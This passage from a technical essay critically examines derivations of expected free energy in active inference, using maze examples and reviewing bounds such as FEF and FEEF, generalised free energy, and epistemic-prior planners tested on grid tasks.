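A later version of the physical argument replaces states with paths, or whole histories of a system over some period. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) explains that this version needs no steady state. The argument uses the most probable path of internal and active states for any given path of sensory states. This removes the difficulty about memory, because the sensory path includes the moment when the animal read the sign.

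In this version, the surprise of an action path, −ln P(π), corresponds to what physicists call its action, and the path of least action is the most probable one. To see how G comes in, we can write this surprise in terms of the states and outcomes that go with the path:

−ln P(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s, π)] − ambiguity

If the predictions Q are correct, this is true of every system by the definition of conditional probability. The sum has the same form as G, with the system's own distribution over outcomes, states and actions in place of the preferred distribution. When ambiguity is zero, −ln P(π) equals the sum, and the probability of each path is exp(−G). Both G and the exponential form of the prior then follow exactly, with a precision of 1.

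The extra condition is that ambiguity is zero. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) meets this condition by restricting the argument to "precise" particles, whose own states don't fluctuate randomly. Champion and colleagues explain that the condition makes uncertainty in sensing negligible. For a system with discrete states, it is the special case in which each state always produces its own distinct outcome and the four formulas for G agree.

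The maze doesn't meet this condition, since the correct arm sometimes contains no food and the animal can't see from the start where the food is. In a maze that did meet it, the animal could always tell from its observations where the food was, and would have no reason to visit the cue place. So the derivation yields exactly G only in worlds where an animal never has to explore to learn the state of the world.

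In a passage that Champion and colleagues quote, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for describing noiseless systems. They keep it in applications so that an agent in a noisy world will seek unambiguous situations and so behave more like a noiseless one. This is a design choice, and possibly a good one, but it changes what the agent does. In the two-room example, suppose one route leads to each room and a system takes the route to the dim room 20% of the time. The surprise of that route is 1.609 nats. Keeping the ambiguity term raises its score to 2.303, and an agent that used these scores as its prior would go to the dim room only 11% of the time.

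It is also unclear what the exact result explains. In the formula, P(o, s, π) describes how the system behaves, so saying that the system's probable paths have low expected free energy under this distribution amounts to saying that its probable paths are probable. The 2022 paper calls the free energy principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which we can use to calculate where a particular ball will go, but not to learn how to throw one. For an animal, we would first have to know the distribution. If we get it by watching what the animal does, we can't use it to explain why the animal does those things.

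Champion and colleagues conclude that the path-based argument connects F and G in the noiseless case but leaves their relation open when outcomes are uncertain given the state. Even an exact derivation would not show that brains compute G. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish the principle of active inference, which they take to follow from basic assumptions about living systems, from the process theory, a hypothesis about the computations that carry it out. A prior over action sequences that an animal holds and acts on belongs to the process theory.

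## Expected free energy and expected log model evidence

Another reason to expect agents to favour action sequences with a low G is that these supposedly bring the most evidence for the agent's model. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes the more likely action sequences as those with the least free energy "(or greatest model evidence)". The connection holds for variational free energy, F, because F is never below surprise, so lowering F to some value ensures that surprise is no higher than that value. Whether G has a similar relation to future outcomes depends on what "evidence" means and on whether G lies above or below it.

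### Two things called evidence

An agent that plans has two probabilities for every future outcome: its forecast, Q(o | π), and the preferred probability, C(o). We can average the logarithm of either one over the predicted outcomes:

expected log predictive evidence = Σ Q(o | π) ln Q(o | π)

expected log preference = Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o)

The first quantity is the negative entropy of the predicted outcomes, so it is highest when the agent knows exactly what it will observe. For the animal in the maze, it is 0 for staying at the start and −0.693 for visiting the cue place or entering an arm. An animal that maximised it would stay and look at the blank, which is the dark-room problem again. The second quantity is −3.141 for all the options. The cue place has the lowest G, but it is not the single best option by either quantity.

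Writing both probabilities as P(o) hides the difference between the probability the model gives to an outcome and the preferred probability. Mirza and colleagues label the average of ln P(o) "expected log evidence" in one line and "extrinsic value" in the next, and explain that this follows if we associate prior preferences with utility. Champion and colleagues point out that preferences usually stay constant during a task, whereas the probability a model gives to an outcome changes as the agent learns. When the sign points left, the forecast probability of food in the left arm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the preferred probability of food is still 0.868. Bayes' rule also requires the model's probability in the denominator, so an agent that divided by the preferred probability would not, in general, get a posterior.

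*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) uses the forecast of outcomes in the formula for G, so preferences drop out. G then equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the information gain. This difference is the ambiguity, which is zero for both the cue place and the start. The paper concludes that active inference favours observations that are "both informative and predictable". It adds that if the action sequence fully determines the outcome, the entropy is zero and minimising G amounts to maximising information gain. But the information gain is also zero in that case, because an outcome the agent can foresee with certainty can't change its beliefs.

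The debate about bounds concerns the preferred distribution. From here on, "expected log evidence" means the average of ln C(o).

### A bound on the wrong side

Millidge and colleagues argue that a free energy of the future should be an upper bound on future surprise, since surprise is what the free energy principle says all systems minimise. If inference is exact, the split of G into preferences and information gives

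G(π) = negative expected log evidence − information gain

Information gain is never negative, so G is a lower bound on the negative expected log evidence. Lowering G therefore doesn't guarantee that the negative expected log evidence falls. If G falls to 2, the negative expected log evidence can still be any value from 2 upwards, whereas an upper bound of 2 would guarantee that it is at most 2.

In the maze, the negative expected log evidence is 3.141 for every option. G is lower than this by 0.693 at the cue place, 0.368 in an arm and 0 at the start. An animal that minimises G therefore chooses the cue place, where the gap is widest. Millidge and colleagues note that tightening this lower bound would require maximising G.

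Minimising G can even lead to lower expected log evidence. We saw that an animal with weak preferences (+1 for food and −1 for no food) reads the sign first even if it thinks the food is in the left arm with probability 0.6. The expected log evidence is −1.646 for entering the left arm and −1.806 for reading the sign. Reading the sign therefore gives 0.160 nats less expected log evidence on this step, but 0.318 nats more information.

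### When G is an upper bound after all

So far the animal has drawn the correct conclusion from whatever it observes. If its inference is only approximate, there is a third term:

G(π) = negative expected log evidence + posterior error − information gain

The agent would form a belief after observing each predicted outcome. The posterior error is the divergence of this belief from the exact posterior, averaged over predicted outcomes. The information gain is also calculated from this belief. G is an upper bound whenever the error is larger than the information gain.

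After the animal enters an arm and sees whether it contains food, the exact posterior gives probability 0.9 to one of the two locations, but the animal may be less confident than that. The table shows G for entering the arm, in nats.

| Belief in the likelier location | Posterior error | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0 | 3.652 |
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 0.082 | 3.213 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.193 | 2.993 |
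| 0.9 | 0 | 0.368 | 2.773 |

G stays above 3.141 until the animal's belief would reach about 0.73. In this example, G is an upper bound only if the animal learns little from what it sees. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because inference reduces the error and an agent that minimises G seeks information. A follow-up paper by Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, reverses the condition in its text, but its inequality agrees with the earlier paper.

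G can also be an upper bound when inference is perfect, if the agent's preferences are over hidden states. The posterior error is then replaced by the divergence, mentioned earlier, between the posteriors the agent would reach from its predictions and those it would reach from its preferences. The table breaks down the G values from the earlier example of an animal with preferences over states.

| Option | Negative expected log evidence | Divergence between beliefs | Information gain | G |
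|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 2.120 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.427 |
| Enter either arm | 1.445 | 1.383 | 0.368 | 2.459 |
| Stay | 3.219 | 0 | 0 | 3.219 |

For this one animal, G is below the negative expected log evidence at the cue place, above it in the arms and equal to it at the start.

This helps interpret two statements in the literature that seem to contradict the lower bound. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, write that G is greater than or equal to the expected negative log preference minus the information gain. Their inequality allows for the extra divergence, but it does not put G above the negative expected log evidence. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* calls G an upper bound on surprise for a system approaching a steady state. If "surprise" there means the negative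 expected log evidence for outcomes, the claim requires the divergence to be at least as large as the information gain, which is true of the arms but not of the cue place.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues set two requirements for a natural extension of F to future outcomes. It should measure the divergence between the agent's posterior and its generative model, as F does, and it should be an upper bound on the negative expected log evidence. They propose the free energy of the future, or FEF:

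FEF(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(o, s)]

This is G with the belief after the outcome in the first logarithm, the substitution we tried when comparing G with F. It follows that

FEF = negative expected log evidence + posterior error

G = FEF − information gain

The error is never negative, so FEF is an upper bound on the negative expected log evidence, and the two are equal when inference is exact. Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018, which they called "predicted free energy".

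Kenny reaches a similar result by a different route. Averaging the variational free energy over future outcomes, without further approximation, gives the divergence of the predicted states from the model's, plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Kenny concludes that the standard G, despite its name, is not the expected value of a variational free energy. The usual derivation requires two approximations. One sets the belief after an outcome equal to the belief before it, and the other replaces the model's joint distribution with the agent's posterior multiplied by the preferred distribution. Taken literally, the first approximation means that outcomes carry no information about states, so it removes the information gain that makes the standard G attractive. Kenny notes that several tutorials take the formula as a definition without trying to justify it.

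### Does this free energy discourage exploration?

Millidge and colleagues split FEF as follows:

FEF(π) = −Σ Q(o, s | π) ln C(o | s) + information gain

C(o | s) is a "biased" likelihood, which gives the probability of each outcome in each state according to what the agent wants. Since the information gain now has a plus sign, the paper concludes that an agent that minimises FEF pursues reward while exploring as little as possible.

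We use the maze as a test. The calculation is our own and assumes exact posteriors and preferences over outcomes. The last column shows the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), a second quantity that Millidge and colleagues propose, which we define below.

| Option | FEF | Information gain | G | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 3.141 | 0.693 | 2.448 | 2.448 |
| Enter either arm | 3.141 | 0.368 | 2.773 | 2.448 |
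| Stay | 3.141 | 0 | 3.141 | 3.141 |

An animal that minimises FEF has no reason to visit or avoid the sign. The preferred joint distribution in this example is C(o) × Q(s | o, π), so the biased likelihood already contains the link between signs and food. The first term of the split is therefore 3.141 minus the information gain, and the subtracted information gain cancels the second term.

The penalty appears if we fix the biased likelihood independently. Suppose it equals C(o) in every state, so that a sign pointing left has the same preferred probability wherever the food is. FEF is then 3.834 for the cue place, 3.509 for an arm and 3.141 for staying, so an animal that minimises FEF avoids the sign. But if we calculate G from the same joint distribution, it is 3.141 for every option, and an animal that minimises G no longer seeks the sign. FEF and G always differ by one information gain,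 and the choice of joint distribution determines whether it appears as a penalty in FEF or a bonus in G. Millidge and colleagues split the joint distribution one way for FEF and the other way for G when they compare them, which makes the contrast look twice as large as it is.

Preferences over states can also produce the penalty. If the animal likes the cue place and the start equally, the two places have the same G, so FEF is 0.693 higher at the cue place.

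The 2021 paper generalises the claim. It distinguishes evidence objectives, which maximise expected log evidence, from divergence objectives, which minimise the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. The two are related by

expected log evidence = −divergence − entropy of predicted outcomes

Millidge and colleagues infer that an evidence objective effectively requires an agent to minimise information gain, because the objective requires low entropy. This would follow if the divergence stayed fixed, but it usually changes. For example, going to the cue place instead of staying raises the entropy by 0.693 nats and lowers the divergence by the same amount, so the expected log evidence stays the same.

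Their main conclusion still holds. We can extend F into the future, keep it as a bound on evidence, and get an agent with no drive to explore. The stronger claim that such an agent is averse to exploring depends on how we write its preferences.

### The free energy of the expected future

Having found no drive to explore in FEF, Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement for G that starts from a different idea: an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants. The free energy of the expected future is

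FEEF(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(o, s | π) − ln C(o, s)]

The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) is the divergence between two joint distributions, one accurate and one biased towards the agent's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) adds the model's unknown parameters to this quantity and derives that the best distribution over action sequences is a softmax of its negative. The FEEF can therefore replace G in the prior without any other change to the decision cycle.

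One advantage of FEEF is that it turns into F once the agent has observed an outcome, provided that the agent's biased model and its accurate model agree about the present, so the agent can perceive and plan by minimising a single quantity. G does not turn into F, because of the first logarithm in G. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires FEEF.

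They also write that agents minimising FEEF "will necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour" to those minimising G, since both quantities contain the same information gain. The maze is a counterexample. With exact posteriors and preferences over outcomes, FEEF equals risk, which is G minus ambiguity. It is 2.448 for both the cue place and an arm, so only G favours the sign. As the earlier coin toss showed, leaving out ambiguity rewards any unpredictable outcome, including noise. Millidge and colleagues describe this reward as a further exploratory term that G lacks, which is generous, since watching a coin toss teaches the animal nothing about the food.

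The 2021 paper illustrates the difference between evidence and divergence objectives with a preferred distribution that has two peaks. It numerically optimizes a predicted distribution for each objective. Under the evidence objective, the prediction collapsed into a narrow spike at the highest point of the preferred distribution, while under the divergence objective it reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

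The paper connects this with probability matching, in which people who could always choose the better of two gambles instead choose each about as often as it pays. Minimising a divergence can produce this behaviour, as Millidge and colleagues say, but only with particular preferences. If one option pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent that chooses the better option 90% of the time is rewarded 82% of the time. This minimises the divergence only if the agent's preferred probability of reward is 82%. If its preferred probability is 90% or more, it should always choose the better option.

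G also has a firmer relation to the divergence objective than the paper allows. Its equation implies that

G = divergence + entropy of predicted outcomes − information gain

The paper says that G is an upper bound on the divergence only when the information gain exceeds the entropy. But the equation makes G an upper bound only when the information gain is no greater than the entropy. This condition always holds when outcomes are discrete and inference is exact, because the last two terms then add up to the ambiguity, which is never negative. Minimising G therefore limits how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones, but it gives no such guarantee for expected log evidence.

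### Two derivations that fail

Millidge and colleagues examine attempts to derive G from expected evidence directly. One copies the standard proof that F bounds surprise. In that proof, we multiply and divide the joint distribution by the approximate posterior inside the logarithm, then use Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. To get G, we can try using the prediction Q(s | π) in place of the posterior. The result is a valid upper bound on the negative expected log evidence:

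Σ Q(o | π) Q(s | π) [ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o, s)]

The bracket is the same as in G, but it is wrongly weighted as if outcomes and states were independent. In G, it is weighted by their joint probability. We could remove the difference by assuming that outcomes and states are independent, or that the belief about states is the same before and after an outcome, but either assumption makes the information gain zero.

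In the maze, this bound is 3.141 for staying, 3.652 for entering an arm, and infinite for going to the cue place. It is infinite there because the weights give positive probability to the sign pointing left while the food is on the right, a combination that has zero probability under the preferred joint distribution. The valid bound therefore ranks the options in the reverse order from G.

The other attempt comes from Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis. It starts from the fact that the divergence of the agent's joint prediction from the biased model can't be negative. Rearranging gives

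FEF ≥ entropy of predicted outcomes

This is true, but the right-hand side is the negative of the expected log *predictive* evidence, so the meaning of "evidence" has changed. The proof then turns FEF into G by assuming that the posterior equals the prediction, which again removes the information gain. Millidge and colleagues grant that this assumption may be defensible in continuous time, once inference has converged, but not in discrete steps.

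The inequality for G can also be false. For example, the lottery described earlier has a G of 0, but the entropy of its predicted outcomes is 0.543 nats. FEF is also 0.543 nats, so the original inequality holds.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) repeats the argument that FEF is the natural extension of F. Researchers have since proposed other derivations of G, which add further priors to the model.

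### Exploring now for evidence later

A defender of G can accept all this and reply that the gap closes with time. Mirza and colleagues explain that information gain disappears once observations stop changing the agent's beliefs, and preferences then determine what it does. In the maze, this happens after the agent reads the sign once, and G then equals the negative expected log evidence everywhere. An agent that explores first may also collect more evidence in total than one that pursues its preferences from the start.

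Millidge and colleagues accept this argument as "valid heuristically" and don't dispute using G to encourage exploration, but they object to the claim that G follows from variational inference or from bounding model evidence. They compare the defence to the usual case for adding a curiosity bonus in reinforcement learning, which is that exploration hurts in the short run but helps in the long run. If that is the justification for the information term, G has the same standing as other objectives with a bonus added because it worked.

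The maze shows that the animal can benefit from exploration without an information term. Suppose the animal has two steps, the food doesn't move, and the animal can choose its second action after seeing the first outcome. The negative expected log evidence over both steps is 3.88 if it reads the sign and then enters the arm shown, and 4.36 if it enters an arm at once and then goes wherever the food now seems more likely to be. An animal that maximised only expected log evidence would read the sign first. It would miss this advantage only if it compared fixed action sequences, all 16 of which score 6.28. The tie in the original example therefore comes from looking only one step ahead, or from planning without accounting for what the animal will learn. Millidge and colleagues similarly write that deriving optimal exploration will probably require a model of several connected time steps and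 of learning itself.

The gap also doesn't have to close. According to the 2021 paper, G should converge on the evidence objective if the environment is ultimately deterministic and the agent's approximate beliefs can match the exact posterior. But if someone hides the food again at random before every trial, the sign provides 0.693 nats of information each time, however long the animal has lived in the maze. The lottery is worse because its information is useless. If every draw has a new hidden ticket, an animal that minimises G will always choose the lottery over guaranteed food, losing 0.402 nats of expected log evidence per draw.

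## Obtaining expected free energy from a single variational objective

An active inference agent perceives by minimising F and plans by minimising G. Extending F to future outcomes in the most direct way does not produce G, so perception and planning seem to need separate objectives. Some researchers have tried to keep F as the only objective by adding terms to the agent's generative model until minimising F leads to the same choices as minimising G. Planning would then be inference in the same sense as perception, and nobody would have to assume G separately.

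### Preferences as part of the model

In their 2019 paper, Parr and Friston treat outcomes that the agent has not yet observed like hidden states, so the agent holds beliefs about them. The preferred distribution, C(o), becomes a factor of the generative model. For one future time step, their generalised free energy is

Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(o | π) + ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o | s) − ln P(s | π) − ln C(o)]

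where P(s | π) is the model's prediction of the state from the agent's belief about the step before. For past steps, C is flat and the agent is certain of the outcome, so the quantity reduces to F. For future steps, we can rearrange it in two ways:

complexity + risk + ambiguity

complexity + expected negative log preference − information gain

This is G plus complexity. In the maze, complexity is zero as long as the animal's beliefs about the future match its model, so the options' scores remain 2.448, 2.773 and 3.141.

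The information gain comes from the first two terms in the bracket. A true variational free energy for joint beliefs about outcomes and states would contain ln Q(o, s | π), which equals the sum of the two separate logarithms only if outcomes and states are independent. If we use the joint belief, the information gain disappears, as it did when we made a similar change to G. Parr and Friston acknowledge that the agent's interest in information depends on this difference. Their objective is therefore F with the information gain subtracted for future steps.

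The future part is an upper bound on expected surprise only if complexity is at least as large as the information gain. They also state that it is an upper bound because a KL divergence is never negative, but the formula adds one divergence (complexity) and subtracts another (the information gain, which they write as a mutual information). At the cue place, complexity is 0 and the information gain is 0.693, so the future part is 2.448, which is less than the expected surprise of 3.141. The future part is an upper bound on risk, since complexity and ambiguity are never negative.

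A second difficulty is that preferences guide action in the new model only because the objective leaves out a normalising term. Multiplying the likelihood by C(o) gives numbers that don't sum to one, so Parr and Friston divide by this term, then drop it as a constant. But as they define it, the term depends on the state. It is 0.782 for the correct arm and 0.043 for the start. If we keep it, an animal that has seen the sign point left scores 0.495 for entering the left arm and 0 for staying where it is, so it has no reason to fetch the food. The normalised model changes what the animal expects to see in each place (even the wrong arm now provides food with probability 0.98) without making any place better than another.

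### Optimistic beliefs about the future

Parr and Friston compared the two kinds of agent in a maze much like ours, except that an agent could not leave the left or right arm after entering it. Both agents had ten action sequences to choose from. In the trial the paper presents, both agents went to the cue first, learned that the reward was on the right, and then went there and found it.

At the start, both agents expected to visit the cue next, but the agent that used expected free energy then expected to stay there. The other agent expected to end up in one of the two arms that might contain the reward. Its preferences about later outcomes had changed its beliefs about later states, which had changed its beliefs about earlier states. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion and compare it to shopping for ingredients because one believes one will eat dinner.

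In this trial the optimistic agent made the better forecast, since both agents did end up in an arm. But the same mechanism can mislead an agent about things it doesn't control. We can apply the update rule to the animal in our maze, looking one step ahead and keeping its belief about the present at 50/50. If the animal considers entering the left arm, it becomes 96% sure that the food will be on the left, and if it considers the right arm, it becomes equally sure that the food will be on the right. These beliefs are incoherent, because the food's location doesn't depend on the animal's choice. They also lower the generalised free energy of entering an arm from 2.773 to 1.393, below the 2.448 of the cue place, so this animal doesn't read the sign. The simulated agent, which had a longer horizon, did read its cue, so the distortion doesn't always remove exploration.

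### Adding priors that reward information

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, look for one objective that treats past and future alike. They multiply the generative model by a preferred distribution over states, C(s), and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. The symbol θ stands for whatever is unknown but fixed during an episode, such as the location of the food:

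- The prior on action sequences is proportional to exp(H[Q(s | π)]). It favours sequences after which the agent could be in many different states.
- The prior on states is proportional to exp(−H[Q(o | s, θ)]), with the entropy averaged over θ. It favours states in which the agent can predict what it will observe.
- The prior on outcomes and states together is proportional to exp(KL[Q(θ | o, s) ‖ Q(θ | s)]). It favours outcomes that would change the agent's beliefs about θ.

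Their proposition states that, with these priors,

F = Σ Q(π) G(π) + KL[Q ‖ P] + constant

where P is the original model, without preferences or added priors, and G is risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. The divergence is a complexity term. Minimising F then gives each sequence a probability proportional to P(π) exp(−G(π) − complexity of π), which is the softmax prior with a precision of 1 and an extra penalty.

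The proof is short because each added prior is the exponential of one piece of −G. The first supplies the entropy that turns expected negative log preference into risk, and the second and third supply ambiguity and novelty. Nuijten and colleagues interpret the entropy as a preference for flexibility, but entropy can also be high when an animal has no control over where it ends up, as when a spinning platform throws it off in a random direction.

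In the maze, reading the sign would remove 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the food, so the third prior gives either sign a weight of exp(0.693) = 2 and the blank at the start a weight of 1. Once the animal has read the sign, it would learn nothing from seeing it again, so the sign's weight falls to 1. The prior on an outcome therefore depends on the animal's current beliefs.

### Optimistic inference and the planning correction

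Treating preferences as a factor in a model can produce poor plans, even when information gain plays no part. Suppose an animal can either take a snack, with a log preference of 2, or climb a ledge. The ledge leads to a feast, with a log preference of 5, one time in ten, and otherwise to nothing, with a log preference of 0. The average log preference is 2 for the snack and 0.5 for the ledge. Ordinary inference weights each result by its exponentiated log preference, which gives exp(2) = 7.4 for the snack and 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 = 15.7 for the ledge. The animal therefore chooses the ledge with probability 0.68, and expects to find the feast there with probability 0.94. Researchers call this optimistic inference, because the animal reasons as if its goal were evidence about how chance events will turn out.

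Long plans create a different problem. Suppose that one of 1,000 continuations leads to a goal with a log preference of 3, and the others don't reach it. The successful continuation has a weight of about 20, and the 999 failures have a weight of 1 each, so inference gives success a probability of 2%. Yet the agent could choose the continuation that works.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the common kinds of inference differ only in how they weight the entropy terms in the variational objective, and that planning has its own set of weights. It also finds that the kinds of inference earlier work used for planning are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. The paper's planning correction adds to F the average entropy of each action given the state before it. F already contains this entropy with a minus sign, so minimizing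 F favors an agent that remains undecided. The correction cancels that term, so the agent commits to one action in each state.

The correction solves the problem of the 1,000 continuations. Nuijten and colleagues say that it also addresses optimism by turning the objective into expected reward. That is true if the agent's predictions, Q, have to follow the model's probabilities. But variational inference normally lets Q differ from those probabilities, with a penalty for the difference. In that case, the ledge still scores ln 15.7 = 2.76 under the corrected objective and the snack scores 2, and the animal now chooses the ledge every time.

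### Why fixed sequences undervalue information

Nuijten and colleagues compared five planners. The first used only preferences, the second added the planning correction, and the third used the epistemic priors without it. The fourth scored fixed action sequences by G in the standard way. The fifth used sophisticated inference, a method from 2020 in which the agent considers each possible outcome of an action, works out what it would then believe, chooses its next action based on that belief, and repeats this to the end of its horizon.

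Looking ahead in this way lowers G in our maze. Every fixed two-step sequence that includes the sign has a G of 5.590. With sophisticated inference, "read the sign, then enter the arm it shows" has a G of 2.448 + 0.741 = 3.189.

The first test was a T-maze with a reliable cue, in which the agent could move only between neighbouring locations. The Reactivity Maze was designed to make fixed action sequences perform badly. It has five ordinary locations, a safe place and a cue, and one of two locations is the goal. When the agent leaves the cue, it lands in one of the five locations at random. A parameter controls how reliably the agent moves, and a failed move takes it to the safe place. Reaching the goal with this parameter at its maximum gives a reward of 1, reaching a wrong location gives −1, and the safe place gives 0.33.

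In DoorKey, the third test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The researchers ran 200 episodes in each of the first two mazes and 100 in DoorKey. The available software for the two established methods could not handle the number of states in DoorKey.

| Planner | T-maze, success | Reactivity Maze, success | Reactivity Maze, visited cue | DoorKey, success |
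|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0% | 89% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Fixed sequences scored by G | 100% | 61% | 66% | not run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 100% | not run |

In the T-maze, the planners without an information term never visited the cue and chose correctly about half the time. Fixed action sequences were good enough there because G rewards the visit itself and the agent replans after seeing the cue.

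The Reactivity Maze is harder because the right final move depends on both where the agent lands and what the cue shows. With the knob at its maximum, the value of a plan to visit the cue depends on what the agent can take into account when choosing its last move.

| Last move depends on | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (a fixed sequence) | 20% | −0.6 |
| where the agent landed | 50% | 0 |
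| where it landed and what the cue showed | 100% | 1 |

Planning a fixed sequence therefore makes visiting the cue look much worse than choosing the safe place, and the information bonus in G has to overcome the difference. Nuijten and colleagues found that the standard planner visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. After a visit, it replanned and usually succeeded.

They credit the success of the epistemic priors to the agent's ability to anticipate its own reactions, which is only partly right. In their model, each planned action depends on the agent's location and the knob, but not on what the cue showed. The planner can therefore anticipate a reward of only 0 from visiting the cue, rather than 1, and still needs the bonus to prefer the cue to the safe place. The planner with the planning correction has the same limitation and no bonus, which explains why it never visited the cue.

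This also limits the paper's claim that the epistemic priors are necessary for seeking information. They were necessary for planners that could not make a later action depend on an outcome. As we saw earlier, an animal that can do so reads the sign even if it maximises only expected log evidence over two steps. None of the five planners both made later actions depend on outcomes and pursued only reward, so the experiments don't show whether the priors add anything to such an agent.

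In DoorKey, the priors and the planning correction were equally successful, because the agent found the key and door by moving around, without a detour to gather information. The researchers conclude that the priors neither helped nor hindered, although they slowed the agent down, to an average of 30.7 steps compared with 27.3.

### Rewriting the priors as entropies

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replace the added priors with explicit entropy terms. They prove that, for each future step, adding the epistemic priors to a model with preferences is the same as adding three terms to its F:

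2 H[Q(o | s, θ)] − H[Q(o | s)] − H[Q(s | previous state, action)]

The first two terms add up to ambiguity minus novelty. In our maze, with θ as the location of the food, their sum is −0.693 nats for the sign, −0.043 for an arm and 0 for the blank. For a coin toss unrelated to the food, the sum is +0.693, so the agent avoids uninformative noise. The third term produces risk by rewarding uncertainty about the next state.

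These terms put G into an objective for inference, but Nuijten and colleagues argue that getting a proper planner also requires adding the planning correction, the entropy of each action given the previous state. They tested the combination on three grids, with 1,000 episodes for each method.

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice with two hidden holes. Its sensors are less reliable for distant squares, but a scan makes all later readings almost exact. In RockSample, each of three rocks may be good or bad, and checking a rock gives one reading, which is more reliable from nearby. The reward is 2 for sampling a good rock, -3 for sampling a bad one, and 1 for leaving. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster. It relies on noisy signs of nearby danger, which a scan makes more accurate for a single step.

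| Terms added to F | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method recalculated the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and omitted the novelty prior. It did well in Frozen Lake because a scan there removes ambiguity from every later step. In RockSample, a check doesn't make later observations less ambiguous, so it is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. Only the agent with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones, while all the others walked straight to the exit.

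The RockSample result of 4.01 is impressive because it is about as high as possible. Each of the three rocks has an even chance of being good, so an agent that never samples a bad one gains 3 on average, and leaving adds 1. But the baselines were weak. The researchers explain that without novelty a check has no value, since sampling an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average. That follows only if later actions cannot depend on the result of the check. A planner that could consider "check, then sample if the rock is good" would expect to gain 1 from each rock, even if its objective gave no value to information for its own sake. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons on planning with incomplete observations, a field in which such plans are standard.

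The results in Wumpus World are harder to interpret. The state entropy term alone raised the success rate from 5.5% to 24.0%, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to the agent's unpredictable movement. But movement is less predictable in Frozen Lake, where the agent slips 10% of the time rather than 1%, and the same term didn't help there. In a separate check, the method with this term reached a stable answer in at most 40% of Wumpus World runs, so some of its behaviour may come from unfinished calculations.

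The experiments also give little direct evidence that G needs the planning correction. Every method with added terms included it, so no experiment tested the information terms without it. In the first paper, the agent with epistemic priors had no planning correction and still succeeded in every episode of the Reactivity Maze.

### Is information seeking still put in by construction?

Millidge and colleagues objected that the information term in G was added by choice and that variational inference does not require it. The new constructions show that we can write the same preference for information into a model, but we can do this with any score, including the distance from the sea that we used to test the self-consistency argument. If we multiply a model by exp(−distance from the sea), its variational free energy becomes the average distance from the sea plus complexity.

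Nuijten and colleagues write that they constructed the priors so that F would split into G and complexity, not to express anything an agent might plausibly believe beforehand. They also offer interpretations, such as a preference for well-predicted observations, but these describe the terms of G. Neither paper gives an independent argument for these three priors, which would have to start from some other fact about agents and arrive at the priors without using G as the target.

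The algebra is exact, but the result differs from ordinary inference. In perception, the model stays fixed while the agent adjusts its beliefs, so a lower F means a better approximation to the posterior. Here the priors contain Q, so the model changes whenever the beliefs do. Nuijten and colleagues treat the normalising constant of each prior as irrelevant, but it also contains Q. If we leave the priors unnormalised, the proposition holds exactly, but the priors are then weights, like the 2 for the sign, rather than probabilities. If we normalise them, the normalising constant can change during the minimisation.

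The moving target may also explain why the agent's free energy rose in DoorKey during the optimisation that was supposed to lower it. This happened when the agent started with no knowledge of the grid. The researchers say that the priors led the agent towards actions that seek information, which increased the entropy contribution to the free energy.

The later paper handles the dependence on Q by introducing separate distributions for the agent's conditional beliefs and adjusting them along with everything else. Some entropies have a plus sign and others a minus sign, so the calculation has to minimise over some quantities while maximising over others. Nuijten and colleagues note that the usual convergence guarantees don't carry over, and they choose the update size separately for each method and environment.

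They also hold beliefs about θ fixed during planning, so that imagined outcomes don't change what the agent believes about the world. Planning therefore follows different rules from perception, although the two now share a formula. Holding beliefs fixed is sensible, but the agent then measures novelty at each future step against the same starting belief, so it can again double-count what it would learn from reading the same sign twice.

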